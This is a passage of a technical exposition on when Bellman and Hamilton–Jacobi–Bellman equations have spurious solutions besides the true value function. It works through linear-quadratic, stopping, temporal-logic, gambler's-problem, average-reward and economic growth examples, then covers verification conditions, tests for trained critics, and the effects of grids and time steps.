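Suppose two bounded functions satisfy the discrete-time Bellman equation, and let D be the least upper bound of the gap between them. Replacing one function with the other changes the value of the next state by at most D, so it changes the right-hand side of the equation by at most γD, where γ is the discount factor. Each function equals its own right-hand side, so the gap between them is at most γD everywhere. Hence D ≤ γD, and since γ is below 1, D must be zero.

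This argument requires a discount factor below 1 and a finite D, but it holds for finite, countable and continuous state spaces. If rewards are also bounded, the true value function is bounded and is the only bounded solution, as in Lee and Sutton's result for a fixed policy. You and colleagues mention that Dimitri Bertsekas and Steven Shreve had proved uniqueness in continuous spaces under regularity conditions.

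Uniqueness can also fail when the states are discrete, as they are on the endless path. Linear-quadratic problems have spurious solutions because the cost grows with the square of the distance from the target. The true value function is also unbounded, so requiring solutions to be bounded would exclude it along with the false ones.

Training on a limited range of states doesn't restore the guarantee, just as training on only the first ten steps of the endless path doesn't. The spurious solution −0.414x² is bounded between x = −2 and x = 2, but the policy derived from it takes the system out of that range.

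### Policies that never reach the goal

In the linear-quadratic example, the wrong root is recognizable because it gives negative costs. Bertsekas (2017), in *Stable Optimal Control and Semicontractive Dynamic Programming*, shows that the Bellman equation can have several solutions even among nonnegative functions. He studies undiscounted, discrete-time problems in which no step has a negative cost and the system can stay at a destination at zero cost once it gets there.

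One of his examples is a system whose state is multiplied by a fixed factor at each step and then shifted by the control u. The only cost is u². With a factor of 2, the next state is 2x + u. Doing nothing costs nothing, so the true value function is zero everywhere, although the state then doubles forever. For V(x) = px², the Bellman equation reduces to

p = 4p / (p + 1),

which has the roots 0 and 3. The function 3x² is the lowest cost of bringing the state to the destination with a linear policy. From x = 1, the best such control is −1.5, which halves the state and costs 2.25. Each later step costs a quarter of the one before, and the total is 3.

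Here the solution that stabilizes the system is not the value function. This doesn't contradict the theorem of You and colleagues, which assumes that the cost reflects every movement of the state, whereas in this problem the cost doesn't depend on the state. If the discounting is light enough, there are again two solutions. With a discount factor of 0.9, the roots are 0 and about 2.89.

Value iteration, a common method that starts from a guess and repeatedly replaces it with the right-hand side of the equation, converges to the wrong root in this example. From p = 0.01 it reaches 2.8 after six rounds and approaches 3. Bertsekas notes that it converges to 3 from every positive start, and stays at the true value only if it starts there.

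He proves that, in such problems, the value function is the smallest solution of the Bellman equation among functions that are zero at the destination and nowhere negative. The value function is the optimal cost over all policies. The largest solution in this class is the optimal cost over policies that reach the destination in a finite number of steps, provided that this cost is zero at the destination. If the two are equal, the class contains only one solution, as it does for shortest paths on a finite map where every round trip has a positive length.

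A Bellman equation can have many solutions. Bertsekas gives an example with one state besides the destination, where the agent can stay at no cost or move to the destination at a cost of 1. The value J of that state must satisfy J = min{1, J}, and every number from 0 to 1 does. The true value is 0, since staying costs nothing. But if the state represents an undelivered parcel, the designer probably wanted the largest solution, 1, which is the cost of delivering it. In that case the mistake is in the cost function, which assigns no cost to delay.

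The same thing can happen when the agent gets ever closer to the destination without reaching it. In a stopping problem that Bertsekas describes, the agent can jump to the destination at a fixed cost or move part of the way at a cost equal to its current distance. Suppose jumping costs 1 and each move halves the distance. An agent that starts at distance 0.1 and never jumps has a total cost of 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + … = 0.2. This is the true value at that distance, while the best policy that reaches the destination has a cost of 1. The function that equals 1 everywhere except at the destination also satisfies the Bellman equation. So does any function that equals the true value in some directions from the destination and 1 in the others. There are therefore infinitely many solutions between 0 and 1, but only the true value function approaches zero near the destination.

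For undiscounted problems with a single goal state, *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* (2025) gives a sufficient condition for the true V to be the only solution of the Bellman equation that is zero at the goal. It also proves that V is unique in this sense exactly when Q is, so estimating Q(s, a) instead of V(s) makes no difference to uniqueness.

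### Goals in temporal logic

Some tasks are easier to state as rules than as rewards. For example, a robot must keep returning to a charging station and never enter a certain room. Linear temporal logic is a formal language for such rules. To train an agent to follow a rule, researchers convert it into a set of accepting states that the agent must keep visiting, and attach rewards to those states.

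*On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues, 2024) examines a widely used method of converting an LTL objective into rewards with two discount factors. Accepting states give a reward of 1 − γ_B and discount later rewards by γ_B, where γ_B < 1. All other states give no reward and discount later rewards by γ. If γ = 1, an agent that visits accepting states forever collects a total discounted reward of exactly 1, so the value of a state is close to the probability of satisfying the objective from there. Several later papers set γ to 1 for this reason.

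Their counterexample has three states. From the start, one action leads to an accepting state and the other to a non-accepting one, and each loops to itself. The accepting state satisfies V = 1 − γ_B + γ_B V, so its value must be 1. The non-accepting state is the loop with no reward and no discounting, so any value satisfies its equation. If the estimate there is 2, the greedy policy goes to that state and never satisfies the rule, although the Bellman equation for each policy holds exactly. This spurious solution does harm with only three states, whereas those in the linear-quadratic problem do harm only when the range of states is infinite.

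Xuan and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, the value function is the only solution if γ is below 1. If γ = 1, it is the only solution that is zero in every rejecting bottom component, meaning a group of states that the policy never leaves and that contains no accepting state. Someone who knows how the states are connected can find these components and set their values to zero. A learner that stores a separate value for each state can instead start with all values at zero, because updates in these components never change them. Starting at zero doesn't guarantee this for a neural network, because adjusting it for one state can change its output for others.

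### The Gambler's Problem

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning includes an exercise about a gambler who wants to reach a target sum. In each round the gambler stakes part of their capital and either wins the same amount or loses the stake. The game ends with a reward of 1 when the capital reaches the target, or with no reward when it reaches zero. Without discounting, the value of an amount of capital is therefore the probability of reaching the target from it.

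Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *The Gambler's Problem and Beyond*, allow stakes of any size and measure capital as a fraction of the target. If the chance of winning a round is 0.4, the Bellman equation for a capital s between 0 and 1 is

V(s) = max over stakes a of { 0.6 V(s − a) + 0.4 V(s + a) },

with V(0) = 0 and V(1) = 1. Staking as much as is useful in every round is optimal, and gives values of 0.16 at a quarter of the target, 0.4 at half and 0.64 at three quarters.

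Wang and colleagues prove that the equation has other solutions, which equal a constant C at every capital strictly between 0 and 1, where C can be any number that is at least 1. A bet small enough to keep the capital in that range is worth 0.6C + 0.4C = C. A bet that might end the game is worth at most C, and strictly less than C if C is above 1. In that case, the greedy policy avoids every bet that could reach the target, so the gambler plays forever and collects nothing.

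These solutions disappear if the gambler has to bet whole coins. A gambler with one coin left can only bet that coin, and losing it ends the game, so the value there can't be as high as C. The solutions also disappear with a discount factor below 1, even with continuous capital, because a small bet would then be worth only γC. The true value function is then the only bounded solution, by the general argument above. This is further evidence that a continuous state space alone does not make uniqueness fail.

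Constant solutions also occur outside gambling. Suppose a problem is undiscounted, rewards come only at the end, and every state offers an action that is certain not to end the episode. Wang and colleagues prove that giving every state before the end the same value C then satisfies the Bellman equation, as long as C is at least the largest reward. For example, a program learning to escape a maze could value every position at 5 and satisfy the equation, even though the exit is worth only 1.

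They suspect that learning algorithms may even be more likely to learn the constant than the true value function. The true value function in the gambler's game has a slope of zero almost everywhere, yet rises from 0 to 1, and it repeats its shape at every scale. A network can only approximate such a function but can represent a constant almost exactly, so the constant may have the smaller Bellman error. This argument is based on the shapes of the two functions, not on measurements of trained networks.

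### Average reward

Other tasks never end and have no natural discount rate, such as running a server for as long as possible. The total reward is then usually infinite, so designers aim for the highest average reward per step, g. In the simplest case, where the best average is the same from every state, the Bellman equation becomes

g + h(s) = max over a of E[ r + h(s′) ],

where h(s) measures how much better or worse it is to start from s than from other states. Adding the same number to h at every state changes both sides equally, so the equation can determine h at best up to a constant.

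A machine that alternates between state A, with a reward of 0, and state B, with a reward of 2, has an average reward of 1. The Bellman equation is 1 + h(A) = h(B) at A and 1 + h(B) = 2 + h(A) at B. Both simplify to h(B) = h(A) + 1, which fixes the difference between the two values but leaves the values themselves undetermined. This is harmless because the greedy policy depends only on differences, and setting h to zero at a chosen state removes the ambiguity.

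Non-uniqueness is more harmful if the system contains separate loops. Suppose an agent must choose once between two loops that both give a reward of 1 per step forever, and entering the second also brings a single bonus of 5. The long-run average reward is 1 per step either way. Each loop has its own free constant, so the equation allows estimates under which the first loop looks better, and an agent that follows them misses the bonus.

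A free constant can also hide a more serious error. You et al. point out that in undiscounted linear-quadratic control, too, the policy depends only on differences in value. An engineer might try to exclude the spurious solution by requiring the value at a distance of 1 from the target to equal its true level, 2.414. The true function 2.414x² meets this condition, but so does −0.414x² + 2.828, whose policy still drives the system away from the target.

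The table gives, for each class of problem, where the extra solutions come from and a condition that removes them.

| Problem class | Source of the extra solutions | Condition that removes them |
|---|---|---|
| Loop with no reward and no discounting | The equation compares the value only with itself | A discount factor below 1, or a value set to zero |
| Undiscounted linear-quadratic control in which the cost reflects every movement of the state | Costs and values grow without limit, so an error can move off to infinity | Among quadratic solutions, a value of zero at the target and above zero elsewhere |
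| Linear-quadratic control in which only the control costs anything | Letting the state drift away is free | Choosing the smallest solution that is nowhere negative |
| Undiscounted shortest-path and stopping problems | Policies that never arrive can cost less than those that do | A value of zero at the destination and nowhere negative, if terminating policies can do as well as any others |
| Temporal-logic goals with γ = 1 | Groups of states with no reward, no discounting and no exit | A value of zero in those groups, or γ below 1 |
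| Gambler's Problem without discounting | The gambler can keep playing forever with small stakes | Values of at most 1 that approach zero as capital does, or whole-coin stakes |
| Average-reward problems | Only differences in value enter the equation | A value fixed at one state, if the system has no separate loops |

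## Proofs that a solution is the value function

A tangent line such as 2k + 0.25 satisfies the HJB equation at every level of capital, so some other condition has to distinguish it from the true value function, k + √k. Most verification theorems are proved the same way, by applying the equation repeatedly along a path and keeping track of what remains at the end.

### The verification argument

Suppose that V satisfies the Bellman equation for the best policy at every state, and that nothing is random. V(s₀) is then the largest value of r + γV(s′) over all actions. Whichever action the agent takes first,

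V(s₀) ≥ r₀ + γV(s₁).

The same inequality holds at s₁, at s₂ and so on. Substituting each one into the last gives, after T steps,

V(s₀) ≥ (discounted rewards of the first T steps) + γᵀV(s_T).

If the agent follows the greedy policy, both sides are equal. The term γᵀV(s_T) is the leftover, the part of V(s₀) that rewards have not yet covered. Now let T grow. The argument needs two conditions:

- On every feasible path, the leftover is not negative in the limit. V(s₀) is then at least the total reward of any path, so V is nowhere below the true value function.
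- On the greedy path, the leftover goes to zero. V(s₀) is then exactly what the greedy policy collects, so V is nowhere above the true value function.

If both conditions hold, V is the value function and the greedy policy is optimal. The same argument works in a random environment if the rewards and the leftover term are replaced by their expected values.

Either condition can fail without the other. In Bertsekas's example, the next state is 2x + u and the only cost is u². With costs written as negative rewards, the wrong solution is V(x) = −3x². Its greedy policy halves the state at every step, so from x = 1 the leftover after T steps is −3 × (1/4)ᵀ, which goes to zero. The second condition therefore holds, and the greedy policy collects −3. The first condition fails because the state doubles at every step if the agent does nothing, and the leftover, −3 × 4ᵀ, falls without limit. The proof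 therefore can't rule out a better policy, and doing nothing is better because it collects 0.

### How 2.25 splits into 0.75 and 1.5

The tangent lines in the growth model fail the second condition. In continuous time, an integral replaces the sum of rewards. Along any path, the discounted value e^(−ρt)V(k) changes at the rate

e^(−ρt) [ V′(k)(f(k) − c) − ρV(k) ],

which the HJB equation limits to at most −e^(−ρt)u(c). Adding up these changes from time 0 to time T gives

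V(k₀) ≥ ∫₀ᵀ e^(−ρt) u(c(t)) dt + e^(−ρT) V(k(T)),

again with equality if consumption is greedy.

Take the line with A = 2 and start with capital of 1, where the line gives 2.25. The greedy policy consumes 0.25 forever, which yields utility at the rate 0.75. With ρ = 1, the discounted total is also 0.75. Capital meanwhile grows as 0.25 + 0.75eᵗ, so the leftover at time T is

e^(−T) × [ 2 × (0.25 + 0.75e^T) + 0.25 ] = 1.5 + 0.75e^(−T).

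It never falls below 1.5. The table compares this line with the true value function, whose greedy policy consumes 1 forever.

| Time T | Line: utility collected | Line: leftover | True value: utility collected | True value: leftover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.250 | 0 | 2.000 |
| 1 | 0.474 | 1.776 | 1.264 | 0.736 |
| 2 | 0.648 | 1.602 | 1.729 | 0.271 |
| 5 | 0.745 | 1.505 | 1.987 | 0.013 |
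| 10 | 0.750 | 1.500 | 2.000 | 0.000 |

By time 10 the planner owns about 16,500 units of capital and still consumes 0.25. The line assigns a value of 2 to each of those units, but the planner never turns them into consumption.

The same line fails in another way if capital starts below 0.25. From k = 0.1, consuming 0.25 uses up all the capital by about time 0.51. The line gives a starting value of 0.45, but the planner has collected only 0.30 by the time capital runs out. The remaining 0.15 is the discounted value that the line assigns to an economy with no capital, which can produce nothing. The HJB equation does not rule this out because it covers only positive levels of capital. Hosoya notes in *On the Fragility* that every line fails in one of these two ways unless capital starts exactly where the line touches the curve.

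In the economy with u(c) = c and square-root output, the entire estimate can consist of the leftover term, which is the discounted value assigned to the remaining capital. With ρ = 1/2, the spurious solution 2e^(√k − 1) gives about 5.44 at k = 4. Its slope is above 1 there and stays above 1 as capital grows, so the greedy policy never consumes and the planner collects no utility. The leftover term stays at about 5.44 forever.

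All these spurious solutions are positive, so they meet the first condition on every path and are therefore upper bounds on the true value function. Only the second condition excludes them.

Requiring the leftover to vanish on every path would also exclude the true value function in the model with the tangent lines. If the planner starts with capital of 1 and never consumes, capital grows as eᵗ, and the leftover under the true value function, k + √k, is 1 + e^(−T/2), which approaches 1. This leftover measures what the planner wastes by saving forever.

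### When the policy is fixed

For a fixed policy there is no maximum over actions and only one path from each state. The inequality becomes an equality, and the transversality condition alone decides whether a solution is the true value function. Lee and Sutton prove this by subtracting the true value function's equation from the candidate's. The rewards cancel, which leaves

error at x = γ^Δ × error at the state reached after time Δ.

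Repeating this k times shows that the candidate's error at the start equals its discounted error at time kΔ. As k grows, the discounted true value at time kΔ goes to zero, because it is the tail of a finite total. The candidate's error at the start therefore equals the limit of the candidate's discounted value at time kΔ. The candidate needs to satisfy the Bellman equation for only one time step Δ, but it must do so at every state.

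If the line with A = 2 is used to estimate the value of consuming 0.25 forever, its error at k = 1 is 2.25 − 0.75 = 1.5, which equals the limit of the leftover. Its error is only 0.25 if it is used to estimate the value of the best policy.

Lee and Sutton need this result for policy iteration, a method that alternates between evaluating a policy and switching to the greedy policy under that evaluation. They prove that each new policy is at least as good as the one before, assuming the evaluation meets the transversality condition in every round. In their simulations of an inverted pendulum, rewards are bounded and discounted, so any bounded evaluation meets the condition.

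The assumption that only one policy's finite value function solves the HJB equation can fail, as a continuous-time version of Bertsekas's example shows. In this example, the state x changes at the rate x + u, where u is the control, and the reward rate is −u² with no discounting. The HJB equation then has the solutions V = 0, which is the value of the control u = 0, and V = −2x², which is the value of the control u = −2x that brings the state toward zero. Both are finite value functions of policies, but only V = 0 is optimal.

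### Bounded rewards and discounting

If the discount factor γ is below 1 and V never exceeds some number B in size, the leftover is at most γᵀB in size on any path, so both conditions of the verification argument hold. The contraction proof reaches the same conclusion and also shows that a solution exists and how to compute it. *The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming* (Light, 2026) gives a short version that covers continuous states and random transitions.

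TV denotes the right-hand side of the Bellman equation as a function of the state. As in the earlier uniqueness argument, applying T to two bounded functions shrinks the largest gap between them, D, to at most γD, so the equation cannot have two bounded solutions. Applying T repeatedly therefore brings any bounded function toward the solution. With γ = 0.9, 44 applications reduce the initial error by more than 99 percent.

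Light shows, without assuming that a best action exists, that this solution is the value function. Let M be the highest possible reward. No policy can earn more than M/(1 − γ), so this constant is an upper bound on the value function. Applying T to it repeatedly gives functions that are also upper bounds and that converge to the solution. The solution is therefore at least as high as the value function.

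For the other direction, choose a small number ε and a policy whose action in each state comes within ε(1 − γ) of the supremum. The losses from falling short add up to at most

ε(1 − γ)(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε.

The policy's value is therefore at least the solution minus ε. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the solution is no higher than the value function.

The proof uses boundedness three times. First, boundedness makes D finite. On the endless path, the gap between the constant 10 and the spurious solution 10 + 0.9⁻ᵗ is infinite, so D ≤ 0.9D holds without contradiction. Second, boundedness gives the starting constant M/(1 − γ). Third, it makes the leftover term go to zero when Light computes the chosen policy's value. Light notes that problems with unbounded rewards or no discounting need further assumptions.

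When states are continuous, TV must also be a function that can be averaged over the next state. The usual condition for this is Borel measurability, and Light cites an example in which the reward is Borel measurable but TV is not. In many such problems, using a wider class of functions resolves this.

A contraction proof can also cover value functions that grow without limit. Peng, Stachurski and Yang (2026) point out in *Dynamic Programming without Contractivity* that the approach extends to weighted norms. One chooses a positive weight w(s) that grows with the state and lets D be the least upper bound, over all states, of the gap between two functions at s divided by w(s). If the expected weight of the next state is never more than b times the present weight, applying T multiplies D by at most γb. When γb is below 1, the equation has at most one solution among functions that grow no faster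 than w.

On the endless path, the weight bᵗ works for any b below 1/0.9, or about 1.111. With b = 1.1, for example, the factor is 0.99. The proof fails at b = 1/0.9, where the factor reaches 1, and the spurious solutions grow as (1/0.9)ᵗ. The weighted norm therefore excludes them but allows functions that grow almost as fast.

### Stability instead of contraction

Without discounting, no weight may produce a contraction. Peng and colleagues replace contraction with a weaker condition on each policy separately. A policy's operator takes a function V and returns the right-hand side of that policy's Bellman equation. Applying it n times gives the expected total reward over n steps plus the expected value of V at the state reached after them.

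The operator is called globally stable if it leaves exactly one function unchanged and applying it repeatedly to any function in a chosen class converges to that function. Convergence can be arbitrarily slow, and slower at some states than at others. For ordinary reward problems with the zero function in the class, global stability means that the leftover vanishes for every policy and every candidate in the class.

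Peng and colleagues assume that all policy operators are globally stable, that they preserve order (a higher function never gives a lower result), and that every candidate has a greedy policy. If the Bellman equation then has a solution in the class, it is the only one there and it is the value function. The reason follows the verification argument closely:

1. Let V be a solution and let σ be its greedy policy. V stays unchanged under the operator of σ, and only the true value of σ does that, so V is what σ really earns.
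2. For any other policy τ, the Bellman equation makes V at least as high as the result of applying the operator of τ to V. Repeated application preserves this inequality and converges to the true value of τ, so V is at least as high as what τ earns.

The assumption fails in the undiscounted loop with no reward, because every function stays unchanged there. It also fails in Bertsekas's example with the growing state, where the leftover of any nonzero candidate px² grows fourfold at each step under the policy of doing nothing.

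Their main application is optimal stopping without discounting, in which an agent pays a running cost at every step until it decides to pay an exit cost and stop. They consider the rule of stopping as soon as the exit cost is no higher than the running cost. If this rule ends the process with probability one, and the expected running costs before stopping have a common upper bound, then their conclusions hold and three standard algorithms converge to the value function.

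In the stopping problem that Bertsekas describes, jumping has a cost of 1 and each move has a cost equal to the current distance. From a distance of 0.1, moving always has a lower cost than jumping, so the rule never stops. The condition fails, as it should, because the Bellman equation for this problem has infinitely many solutions.

Peng and colleagues also treat a classical statistical problem in which an observer pays for each observation and must decide which of two probability distributions is producing the data. Their proof requires only that the two distributions differ. The observer may need a very long time to become confident, so there is no fixed deadline for a contraction proof to rely on.

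### Uniqueness in growth models

In *On the Fragility*, Hosoya assumes that an optimal plan with continuous consumption exists from every starting stock, that output is a concave function of capital, and that two further conditions hold:

- The worth of an extra unit of consumption falls from infinity to zero as consumption grows.
- The slope of f is above the discount rate ρ at some level of capital, and below ρ but still positive at another.

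The value function is then the only increasing and concave classical solution of the HJB equation. The planner can recover an optimal plan from it by always choosing consumption c so that u′(c) = V′(k).

Hosoya does not assume that an optimal plan exists in *On the Basis*, where all the conditions on the model concern utility, production and the discount rate, including one that keeps the value function finite. The candidate must be increasing and concave and must meet a growth condition,

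e^(−ρT) V(k⁺(T)) → 0 as T grows,

where k⁺(T) is the capital of a planner who never consumes. Among such functions, the value function is the only classical solution. Hosoya's later paper on non-smooth fiscal policy proves the same for viscosity solutions. That version allows kinks in the production side of the model, which can arise when a government switches its spending rule at some threshold.

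The proofs use the conditions to show that the leftover on the greedy path cannot stay positive or negative. No plan accumulates capital faster than one without consumption, so the growth condition keeps the leftover from staying positive. At low levels of capital, where the slope of f exceeds ρ, the greedy planner lets capital grow. Capital therefore never falls below some positive level, which keeps the leftover from staying negative. This lower bound on capital matters for logarithmic utility, for example, where the value falls toward minus infinity as capital approaches zero.

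If the slope of f is below ρ at some point, every increasing and concave function meets the growth condition. Since f is concave, capital then cannot grow as fast as e^(ρt) in the long run, and a concave V grows at most linearly in capital.

Let u(c) = 2√c, f(k) = k and ρ = 1. The utility function is ordinary and meets the first condition in the list above, but the slope of f always equals ρ. The HJB equation becomes V = kV′ + 1/V′, another Clairaut equation. The true value function is 2√k, but every tangent line Ak + 1/A with A > 0 is a spurious solution, so changing the utility function alone does not remove the tangent lines.

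With A = 1, the line gives 5 at k = 4, where the true value is 4. The line's greedy policy is to consume 1 forever, which yields only 2 of the 5, and the other 3 is leftover. The growth condition excludes all these lines because their leftover approaches Ak when nothing is consumed. The true value function meets the condition because its leftover under the same plan is 2√k × e^(−T/2), which goes to 0 as T grows.

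But the growth condition still allows the function that equals k + 1 for k ≤ 1 and 2√k for k > 1. This function is also an increasing, concave classical solution, and it agrees with the true value function at high levels of capital. Starting from k = 0.25, its greedy policy uses up all the capital by about time 0.29. By then the planner has collected 0.5 of the 1.25 that the function assigns to the starting point. The remaining 0.75 is the discounted value that the function assigns to having no capital. A slope of f above ρ at low levels of capital would have prevented this.

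The growth condition can also be too strict. In the model with u(c) = c + √c, it rules out the true value function as well as the tangent lines. Hosoya gives a similar example with u(c) = c and calls it pathological. The value function in that example solves the HJB equation but does not meet the growth condition.

The table lists the conditions that each counterexample breaks.

| Model | What goes wrong | Conditions that fail |
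|---|---|---|
| u = c, f = k, ρ = 2 | No classical solution | An extra unit of consumption is always worth 1; the slope of f is never above ρ; no optimal plan exists |
| u = c, f = √k | Infinitely many solutions, none of them the value function | An extra unit of consumption is always worth 1; no optimal plan exists for large stocks |
| u = c + √c, f = k, ρ = 1 | Infinitely many solutions besides the value function | An extra unit of consumption is always worth more than 1; the slope of f always equals ρ |
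| u = 2√c, f = k, ρ = 1 | Infinitely many solutions besides the value function | The slope of f always equals ρ |
| u = −1/c, f = √k | V = 0 is a solution | None in the model, but V = 0 is not increasing |

Bounding a candidate between two known functions can also exclude spurious solutions. In the model with u(c) = 2√c, suppose a solution V lies between 0 and some multiple of √k. The first condition of the verification argument holds because V is never negative. The second holds because capital grows no faster than eᵗ, so the leftover is at most a multiple of e^(−T/2), and V is zero if the capital runs out. V must therefore be 2√k. The lines and the combined function lie outside these bounds near k = 0.

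Some proofs that a solution is the value function use conditions that compare functions by order, without measuring the distance between them. The economist Takashi Kamihigashi developed such conditions for discrete time, and Hosoya mentions Kamihigashi's iteration techniques as a way to do without the usual terminal condition.

### What to check in a trained agent

A programmer cannot verify a critic at every state, but several of these conditions are easy to test. If every reward lies between r_min and r_max and the task never ends, the true value lies between r_min/(1 − γ) and r_max/(1 − γ). For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the range is 0 to 100, so an estimate of 130 is wrong even if its Bellman error is zero. On the endless path, where every reward is 1 and γ = 0.9, the only possible value is 10, so the test rules out every spurious solution. Some programmers force the critic's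 output to stay within the range. An exact solution at every state must then be the true value function, but the restriction can also hide out-of-range estimates that would have revealed a problem.

When rewards have no useful bounds, their sign may still rule out some solutions. If a cost can never be negative, a negative estimate of it, such as −0.414x² in the linear-quadratic problem, must be wrong. A network whose output is positive everywhere except at the target passes this test by design. The tangent lines also pass, because both they and the utility in that model are positive.

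To test growth, one can evaluate the critic at larger and larger states and compare how fast its values grow with how fast the system can reach those states. If the values grow as fast as discounting shrinks them, the leftover term may not vanish. This is a reason to investigate further but doesn't prove an error, because the test also flags k + √k.

The most direct test is to run the greedy policy from a state s₀ for T steps, add up the discounted rewards and compare the total with V(s₀). In a random environment, the total has to be averaged over many runs. The runs also have to be long, because with γ = 0.99 the discount takes 459 steps to fall below 1 percent. As T grows, the gap between V(s₀) and the total would approach zero for the true value function, but would level off at 1.5 for the line with A = 2.

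The total must exclude the critic's estimate for the last state. Programs often add that estimate when they cut a run short, but for the line with A = 2, doing so would make the total 2.25 however long the run lasts and hide the error.

If the critic is bounded and the run is long enough, the leftover term is negligible, and any remaining gap must come from chance variation or from Bellman errors at the states the agent visited.

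A critic that passes this test correctly predicts the return of its own greedy policy, but that policy may not be optimal. Bertsekas's −3x² would pass perfectly. Detecting the error requires trying other policies to see whether any of them gets a higher return than the critic predicts, as doing nothing does in Bertsekas's example.

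## What changes between continuous and discrete time

The tangent lines that solve the growth model's differential equation also appear when time moves in steps, as a savings problem shows. The example doesn't come from the literature, but the algebra is short enough to check by hand.

### The same spurious solutions in whole steps

A saver with capital k consumes an amount c between 0 and k, and the rest grows by a factor of 1/b before the next step. The discount factor is also b, here 0.9, and the utility is c + √c, as in the growth model. The Bellman equation is

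V(k) = max over c from 0 to k of { c + √c + b V((k − c)/b) }.

The true value function is k + √(k/(1 − b)), which is k + √(10k) when b = 0.9. By the same argument as in the growth model, the linear part of utility then contributes at most k and the square-root part at most √(10k). Consuming k/10 at every step, which keeps capital constant, reaches both limits.

Now let W equal the true value function up to k = 2.5 and follow its tangent there, 2k + 2.5, at higher levels of capital. If capital is above 2.5 and stays above it, the right-hand side of the equation is

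c + √c + 0.9 × [ 2(k − c)/0.9 + 2.5 ] = 2k + 2.25 + √c − c.

This is largest at c = 0.25, where it equals 2k + 2.5, as the equation requires. If capital starts above 2.5, the next capital, (k − 0.25)/0.9, is also above 2.5. Consuming enough to bring capital below 2.5 is no better, because W lies below the tangent there. If capital starts at or below 2.5, consuming k/10 keeps it where W has the same value and slope as the true value function, and this choice is still the best because W is concave. W therefore solves the equation exactly at every level of capital.

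At k = 10 the true value is 20, while W gives 22.5. The greedy policy under W consumes 0.25 at every step, which earns 0.75 × 10 = 7.5. The policy never earns the other 15. Choosing a different point of tangency gives another solution, so there are infinitely many.

In discrete time, the line 2k + 2.5 does not satisfy the Bellman equation at every level of capital. A saver with capital of 0.1 cannot consume 0.25 in one step, so the right-hand side of the equation is about 2.67, while the line gives 2.70. In continuous time, consumption is a rate, so even a saver with very little capital can consume at a rate of 0.25 for a moment.

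The solution becomes unique again if capital is capped, so that the saver loses anything above 10. Utility is then bounded, and the contraction proof shows that the Bellman equation has only one bounded solution. The true value function does not change, because the best plan never lets capital grow. But W no longer satisfies the equation at k = 10. The best choice there is to consume 1, which keeps capital at 10 and makes the right-hand side 2 + 0.9 × 22.5 = 22.25. Since W(10) is 22.5, the Bellman error is 0.25. Value iteration starting from W would shrink the largest value error by at least a tenth in every round.

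Lee and Sutton prove that, for a fixed policy, a differentiable function satisfies the continuous-time equation at every state if and only if it satisfies the Bellman equation for every length of time step. Satisfying the Bellman equation for a single step length is a weaker requirement, so discrete time can allow more spurious solutions than continuous time. For example, if positions on the endless path are real numbers and each step advances by 1, the number z in the extra term can differ between positions 0.3 and 0.4, because no number of steps connects them.

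### What a grid leaves out

Programs often replace a continuous range of states with a finite grid. If the discount factor is below 1, the equation on the grid has exactly one solution, whether or not the original equation does. In the savings problem, the highest grid point acts as the cap.

Whether the spurious solution disappears depends on how the program handles the edge of the grid. Some programs let the state leave the grid and extrapolate the estimate linearly beyond the last points. W is already linear there, so the extrapolation reproduces it exactly and the spurious solution returns.

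Bertsekas describes the choice of grid as an open question. For both the stopping problem and the linear-quadratic problem whose cost depends only on the control, he expects any reasonable grid to give an equation with one solution. This solution approximates the true value function. The original equation's largest solution, which is the lowest cost among policies that reach the destination, has no counterpart on the grid.

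In the stopping problem, a jump costs 1 and each move halves the distance to the destination. Suppose the smallest distance on the grid is about 0.001. The next move from there has to end at the destination, so a policy that would otherwise only approach the destination now reaches it. That move costs about 0.001, so a value of 1 no longer satisfies the Bellman equation at that point. Working outward from there gives a value of about 0.2 at distance 0.1, which is close to the true value.

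For the linear-quadratic problem, in which the next state is 2x + u, the result again depends on what happens at the edge. If the run ends there at no further cost, zero is the only solution. If the program instead holds the state at the edge, staying there adds no cost, so without discounting the edge can have any value from zero up to the cost of returning to the destination.

A designer who wants the parcel delivered needs the solution that is lost on the grid. Bertsekas suggests adding a small penalty δ for every step away from the destination and solving that problem on a grid, but he leaves open what happens as δ goes to zero. The stopping problem shows the difficulty. From a distance of 0.1, moving has a total cost of about 0.2, plus δ for each move. With δ = 0.01, jumping becomes the better choice only after about 80 moves, so the grid would need points as close to the destination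 as 10⁻²⁵.

### Shorter time steps

With a discount rate ρ and a time step d, the discount factor per step is e^(−ρd), which approaches 1 as d shrinks. The contraction proof works for any positive d, but the contraction weakens as d shrinks. An estimate that is too high by 1 everywhere has a Bellman error of 1 − e^(−ρd), or about ρd when d is small. In the worst case, the value error is about 1/(ρd) times the Bellman error.

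This growth is harmless if the Bellman error shrinks in proportion to d. For example, if a program overestimates the reward rate by 0.01, its error per step is 0.01d, and the resulting value error is about 0.01/ρ for any small step. Errors that do not shrink, such as those due to a network's limited accuracy, are dangerous. When ρ = 0.1, a Bellman error of 0.001 allows a value error of about 0.01 with one-second steps, but about 1 with 0.01-second steps.

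Keeping the discount factor fixed would avoid the weak contraction, but it changes the problem. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019) point out in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* that an agent with discount factor γ plans about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. With γ = 0.99 this is 100 steps, which is ten seconds at ten steps per second but only a tenth of a second at a thousand. The equation still has one solution, but it is the value function of an agent that plans over a much shorter time. Scaling the discount factor keeps the horizon constant in seconds, but the horizon then contains many more steps. In *Continuous-time reinforcement learning*, a talk on estimating values from trajectories observed at intervals, Mou names such long horizons as a weakness of methods that learn without a model of the environment.

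### Action values that no longer depend on the action

An agent that learns Q(s, a) has a further problem with short steps, because an action that lasts only a moment hardly affects the total reward. The same expansion that gave the HJB equation shows how small the effect is:

Q(s, a) ≈ V(s) + d × [ r(s, a) + V′(s) f(s, a) − ρV(s) ].

The action appears only inside the bracket, which is multiplied by d. As d goes to zero, Q(s, a) approaches V(s) for every action, so in the limit Q can't be used to choose a greedy action.

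In the corridor with a reward of 1 at either exit and ρ = 0.1, the value five metres from an exit is about 0.607. Walking toward that exit for one step of length d keeps this value. Walking away for one step and then turning back lowers it by 0.607 × (1 − e^(−0.2d)), which is the gap in the last column below.

| Time step d, in seconds | Discount factor per step | Worst-case value error per unit of Bellman error | Gap between the two actions |
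|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.905 | 10.5 | 0.110 |
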